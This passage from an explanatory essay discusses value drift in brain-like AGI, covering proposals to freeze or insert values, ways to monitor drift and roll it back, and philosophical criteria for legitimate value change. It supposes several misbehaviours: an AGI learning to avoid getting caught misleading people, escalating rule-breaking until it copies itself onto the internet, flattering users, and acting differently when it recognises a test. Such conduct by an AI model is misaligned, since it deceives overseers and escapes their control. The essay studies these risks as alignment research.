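This resembles early stopping, a standard machine learning technique in which developers end training before a model starts to fit the noise in its data. Early stopping works when a model learns the real pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn its values in that order. He expects it to learn to seem honest first, as with Hugh's approval. The rule "don't get caught misleading people" is no more complicated than "don't mislead people", since both require the AGI to track what the other person believes. Stopping early would then only preserve the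 worse rule.

Stopping the updates early also makes the AGI harder to predict, because its values then depend on what it happened to learn first. If the updates continue, developers can at least study the reward function and ask which strategies would score highly, although they will miss some that a more capable AGI would find. Byrnes considers this unpredictability a minor problem compared with the way the AGI's concepts would shift after the updates stop.

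The closest human parallel to a frozen desire is a phobia. A man who still fears garden spiders after thousands of encounters has one reaction that no longer updates. He manages because most of his other reactions still update, so he can avoid cellars, ask his wife to deal with the spider, or learn to laugh at himself. An AGI with all its desires frozen would have no such flexibility if one of them turned out badly.

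### Inserting one value and protecting it

Developers could instead choose a value themselves. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a plan in 2022, and Byrnes proposed another in 2023. Wentworth expects an AI's beliefs and desires to be mixed in one large learned structure, while Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to store them separately, which would let developers edit its desires directly.

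In Byrnes's version, developers would give the concept of human flourishing a very high, protected score. To find the concept, they would let the AGI learn about the world, perhaps by watching videos, and look for the neurons that become active when somebody talks about human flourishing. They would then check that these neurons represent the concept.

Byrnes compares the result to a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. She becomes devoted to the moon, buys moon posters, and would be horrified if a villain threatened to blow it up. Nobody could predict exactly how she would express this devotion, and Byrnes admits he couldn't predict what the AGI would do for human flourishing either.

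The plan could go wrong early if the developers picked the wrong neurons, such as those that represent a person saying the words "human flourishing". They would also have to act after the AGI understood the concept but before it could resist them. And the AGI would need other desires to function. Byrnes expects any action that regularly serves a valued goal to acquire some value of its own. The AGI might therefore come to like recharging its batteries, and later decide that it cared about some such activities for their own sake. Even if all this went well, the meaning of "flourishing" could still shift as the AGI learned.

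In 2024, a team at Anthropic tried something similar to the first step. They found a pattern inside the language model Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplified it. Claude then mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, and when asked about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that developers can find a concept in a large network and make it dominate behaviour. But the team amplified the pattern while the model was answering and did not teach it a lasting desire, so the demonstration can't show whether an inserted value would survive years of learning. It does show that a system can be obsessed with something without caring for it sensibly.

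### Omega and the aliens

Byrnes has also considered letting values update in some situations but not others. He illustrates this with a story about Omega, an all-powerful being who hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for anyone on Earth ever to meet, and would prevent 100,000 people from ever catching HIV. No one would find out. Byrnes would press it. Omega returns every day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. He would refuse, and he thinks almost everybody would.

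Suppose that an AGI in a laboratory gets away with breaking a minor rule and earns reward for it. It tries something slightly worse and gets away with that too. Over time it learns that breaking rules undetected is a good idea in general, and eventually it might copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

Byrnes asks why the same sequence of rewards would corrupt the AGI but not him. The AGI's reward depends only on what others can observe, so an undetected offence doesn't reduce it. But his reward depends partly on his thoughts, so thinking about the aliens' suffering hurts him however far away they are.

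He originally gave much of the credit to selective updating, which in his account also keeps people caring about absent friends. A programmer could write a rule of this kind as

V ← V + g × α × (prediction error)

where g is 1 when the AGI's cameras and microphones detect a person and 0 at all other times. What the AGI had learned in company would then remain when it was alone.

In *Notes*, Byrnes concludes that he had overstated this connection. Pausing updates does not make anyone kind, and by itself it tends to produce phobias and excessive caution. In the Omega story, what matters is that the reward function responds to the right object, the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering. This correction seems right. An AGI rewarded only for praise would learn to seek praise whenever g was 1, and the rule would merely stop it from unlearning this in private.

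The rule could still help preserve a good value the AGI already had. But it would make the AGI's moral development depend heavily on which people it spent time with. If the AGI could choose its visitors, or switch g on by playing a recording of a human voice, it would partly control that development itself.

### Better drives

Developers need to design a reward function that responds to the right thing, and Byrnes regards this design as by far the most important decision they would make. For something like Sympathy Reward, the code would have to detect when the AGI was thinking about another person's feelings. The AGI's concept of suffering would be somewhere in its unlabelled world model, so the developers would need a way to find it.

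Developers could look for the relevant neurons and label them by hand, the approach Byrnes currently leans towards. But this brings back the updating dilemma. If they label the neurons once, the neurons may come to represent something else as the AGI learns. If they keep correcting the label with new examples, the AGI's reactions will follow any errors in those examples.

Alternatively, developers could imitate the brain more closely by giving the AGI humanlike emotions and letting it recognise the same emotions in others. Byrnes would like to leave out spite, but he worries that an agent may be unable to simulate an emotion it can't have. The AGI might therefore need a little spite, or need spite only during training. He also thinks a detailed model of human emotions would help with any of these approaches, but nobody has one.

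Most people have social drives, yet some become scrupulously honest and others cheat whenever they can. Byrnes hopes to learn from these differences. He suspects that people vary in personality largely because their innate drives differ in strength, and he plans to compare this idea with the large literature on personality. If he could work out which strengths tend to produce honest adults, programmers would have a better starting point, though they would still need to know whether the same settings worked in a machine.

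### Keeping radical novelty at a distance

Byrnes's current favourite plan, which he expects to fail, is to build an AGI that loves working out what is true and telling people about it. It could read every book and website but not write to them. Its job would be to think about how humanity could protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence, and to discuss the options with people.

This would delay some drift, because the AGI would start work before anyone had built the strange technologies most likely to confuse its values. While the world was still familiar, it could consider how a technology such as mind copying might affect its idea of a person.

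Old Order Amish communities in North America do something similar. Before they accept a new device, they consider how it would affect family and community life, and they have preserved a distinctive way of living for generations. But most Amish children also leave school after the eighth grade, which limits their exposure to unfamiliar ideas. An AGI whose job was to think about unprecedented futures could not have that protection. As Byrnes notes, rigorous armchair philosophy can change an agent's basic categories without new technology.

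The delay might also be short. In the scenario Byrnes has in mind, other groups could build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two, and quite possibly within months. The AGI might also find that it couldn't understand a dangerous technology without researching it. Byrnes suggests it should then explain this to people and let them decide, but they might be in a hurry by then.

### Relying on the agent's own foresight

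An AGI might be better than its developers at noticing threats to its values. Byrnes would let values update partly because an AGI with foresight would avoid the worst changes, as he avoids cigarettes.

Gradual changes are harder to limit. Byrnes mentions a longer version of the Gandhi story, the legend of Murder-Gandhi, in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost entirely against killing. But each pill would make the next slightly easier to accept. If he foresees this, he can decide to stop after five pills, and arrange beforehand to lose something he treasures if he takes a sixth.

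An AGI could bind itself in the same way if it could tell how far its values had moved. Pills are easy to count, but an agent may not notice that a conversation has shifted its sympathies by 1 per cent. The AGI would also have to decide which changes to resist. If it protected every concept it started with, it would preserve accidents of its early training along with its best values. It might do better to predict where a whole series of changes would end, and refuse them if the result was something it recognised as terrible, such as torture.

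An AGI that could foresee changes to its values would also protect bad values as carefully as good ones. Byrnes believes that if his proposed designs worked at all, the AGI would choose to keep the values those designs gave it, though he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

One of Byrnes's readers suggests limiting the damage from drift rather than the drift itself. If an AGI were risk-averse enough, it would prefer a modest but certain payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over the world, almost regardless of what else it wanted. Byrnes replies that the same caution might make it tell people what they wanted to hear. In his example, pleasing but useless advice is sure to earn $500 today, whereas honest advice might be rejected and earn nothing. The proposal also assumes that the risk aversion lasts. If developers had instilled it by training, continual learning could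 weaken it like any other disposition.

### Watching for change

No proposal so far is reliable enough for developers to stop checking for drift. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that the usual practice of testing a system before release is inadequate if the system keeps learning, because each copy will change differently. Ideally, developers would test again after every update, but they couldn't do this for a general-purpose system that learned constantly from millions of users.

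Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many copies of a system through long simulated histories before release. Testers could script some of these histories, let simulated users react to the system in others, and sometimes let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would measure the system's abilities and tendencies with its learning switched off, because the tests could otherwise change it. They could use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a copy in a given state will change after particular experiences and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast.

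Most of this is still a proposal. Researchers have tried some of the parts, mainly on language models and over short periods.

| Method | What researchers have tried | What remains a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests on fixed dilemmas | Asking a model the same questions before and after a task or a stage of training | Testing an agent at intervals through years of learning |
| Copies with different reading and company | Giving one model different texts or debating partners | Following many copies through long, separate histories to measure their spread |
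| Comparing stated with acted values | Checking whether a model's choices match its opinions | Repeating the check as an agent learns, when acting on a value costs it something |
| Forecasting | Predicting how a model responds as evidence builds up in one conversation | Predicting lasting changes in an agent's values |
| Saved states | Restoring an earlier version by hand | Pausing or reversing learning automatically when a monitor detects trouble |

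Fixed dilemmas make it easy to compare results, but an AGI might remember them and repeat its earlier answers. Testers could keep some dilemmas secret and add new ones with the same structure. They would also need borderline cases of a concept to detect refinements like Clara's. With three or more rounds of tests, they could begin to separate lasting changes from passing ones, as Kiley and Vaisey did with people.

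The choice of baseline also affects whether testers detect drift. Suppose an AGI's average answer moves by one point a month, always in the same direction, and an alarm goes off at a change of five points. The alarm will never go off if testers compare each month's average with the previous month's, but it will go off in the fifth month if they compare each average with the one at release.

Copies raise a different problem. Some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially. If the difference starts at d₀, then after t weeks it is roughly

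d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the copies separate. To use invented figures, suppose λ is 0.5 a week, testers can measure an AGI's state to within 0.001, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 0.1. They can then forecast about nine weeks ahead. Measuring the state ten times as precisely would gain them fewer than five more weeks. Nobody knows whether the values of a brain-like AGI would behave like this. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, one pair of diverging copies could reveal chaos, but no number of well-behaved pairs could rule it out.

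An AGI might also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into whichever one its experiences led to. If 1 per cent of histories led to a dangerous pattern, testers who ran 50 copies through simulated histories would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of them. With 300 copies, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the simulated histories resemble real ones. An attacker could search for the rare history that testers had missed, and an AGI that recognised the test could behave differently during it.

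Developers could also design the learning process to be easier to monitor. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that bring nearby states closer together, limits on how much an agent can learn before its next check, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning. A rule that brought states together would work like the pull in a set-point model, with the same risk that the set point was bad.

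Rollback has worked in at least one simple case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the new version flattered users. OpenAI later said that its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The company could easily reverse the update because it had made one central change and still had the old version. Rolling back an AGI that had worked for a year would erase a year of learning, so its owners would be tempted to wait. A rollback also would not undo the AGI's influence on people in the meantime.

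### Which changes to allow

A monitor can detect that an AGI has changed its mind about animals, but developers must still decide whether to reverse the change. Reversing every change in values would also rule out every improvement.

Ammann judges a change by how it comes about. Her main criterion is self-determination, roughly the extent to which the person takes part in the change and could have stopped or redirected it. The woman who learns to love opera does well by this standard because she chose the class and can stop going. A man whose employer gradually persuades him that his worth depends on his sales figures does badly, particularly if the employer has made it hard for him to notice what is happening.

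The criterion seems right about many human cases, but people can use their freedom to limit their later freedom. If a woman signs a legal agreement that stops her from giving up a course of treatment, and later wants to give it up, it is unclear whether self-determination favours her earlier or her later self. Another difficulty is that nobody forms values in isolation. Governments have encouraged aggressive patriotism for their own purposes, and employers have encouraged devotion to careers, yet the people involved often feel that these values are fully their own. Ammann accepts that no one can escape their surroundings completely, but hopes that some ways of thinking at least help people notice the limits of their ideology.

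The criterion is even harder to apply to an AGI. Its programmers would have chosen its reward function before it existed, so it could never have consented to its first values. If it later changed them by careful reasoning, free from outside pressure, the change would count as self-determined even if the AGI concluded that people didn't matter. Developers would therefore have to judge the new values as well as the process that produced them, at least in the worst cases.

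Some people would prefer to fix the AGI's deepest values and let only the others change. A commenter on Ammann's work argues that a person's ultimate values are the ones they would never want to lose, and that legitimate change affects only the means of achieving them. The commenter concedes that real people aren't coherent enough to have such values, and often can't tell them apart from the rest. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) allows that some values are more fundamental than others, meaning that they change less easily. Not wanting to be hungry, for example, is harder to change than liking a particular food. This supports protecting some of an AGI's values more than others, but not making any of them permanent.

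The main argument against making an AGI's values permanent is that people have often been wrong. An AGI that learned its values from respectable Europeans in 1700 and froze them would probably have defended slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that people should leave room to change their minds because they have made many mistakes before, and Ammann extends this argument to values. She also thinks that preventing legitimate value change can itself be a harm, because it takes away people's freedom to shape their own lives.

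That second point may not apply to an AGI, which might have no claim to such freedom. But an AGI with frozen values could also hold back the people who use it. Ammann cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how an explicit measure can narrow attention. A student who works only for grades may stop noticing that a subject is interesting. Similarly, if a company's AI selects job applicants by fixed criteria, the company may never meet the unusual candidate who would have changed its idea of a good employee.

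Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this risk. Each simulated user has an AI assistant that keeps a record of the user's values and pulls the user towards that record. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and the values that suit them best change too. If one leaves out the influence of friends and random changes, and lets circumstances move steadily, it follows from their equations that the user ends up behind by

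lag = (v / w) × (1 + a / r)

where v is how far the best-suited values move in each step, w is how strongly the user learns from experience, a is the strength of the assistant's pull, and r is how quickly the assistant updates its record. With invented values of 1 for v and 0.1 for w, a user without an assistant lags by 10 units. If a is 0.2 and r is 0.05, the lag is 50. If the assistant updates its record ten times as fast, the lag falls to 14. The problem is therefore less the pull itself than a strong pull towards an outdated record.

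The same arithmetic would apply to an AGI that developers kept pulling back towards its earlier values. But the model's target is whatever suits present circumstances, and sometimes people ought to resist that. Someone who lagged behind public opinion in Germany in the 1930s may have been a better person for it. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that fitting in is morally right, and they accept that resistance can be a duty. A developer who saw an AGI's values falling behind those of the people around it would still have to work out whether the AGI or the people had drifted.
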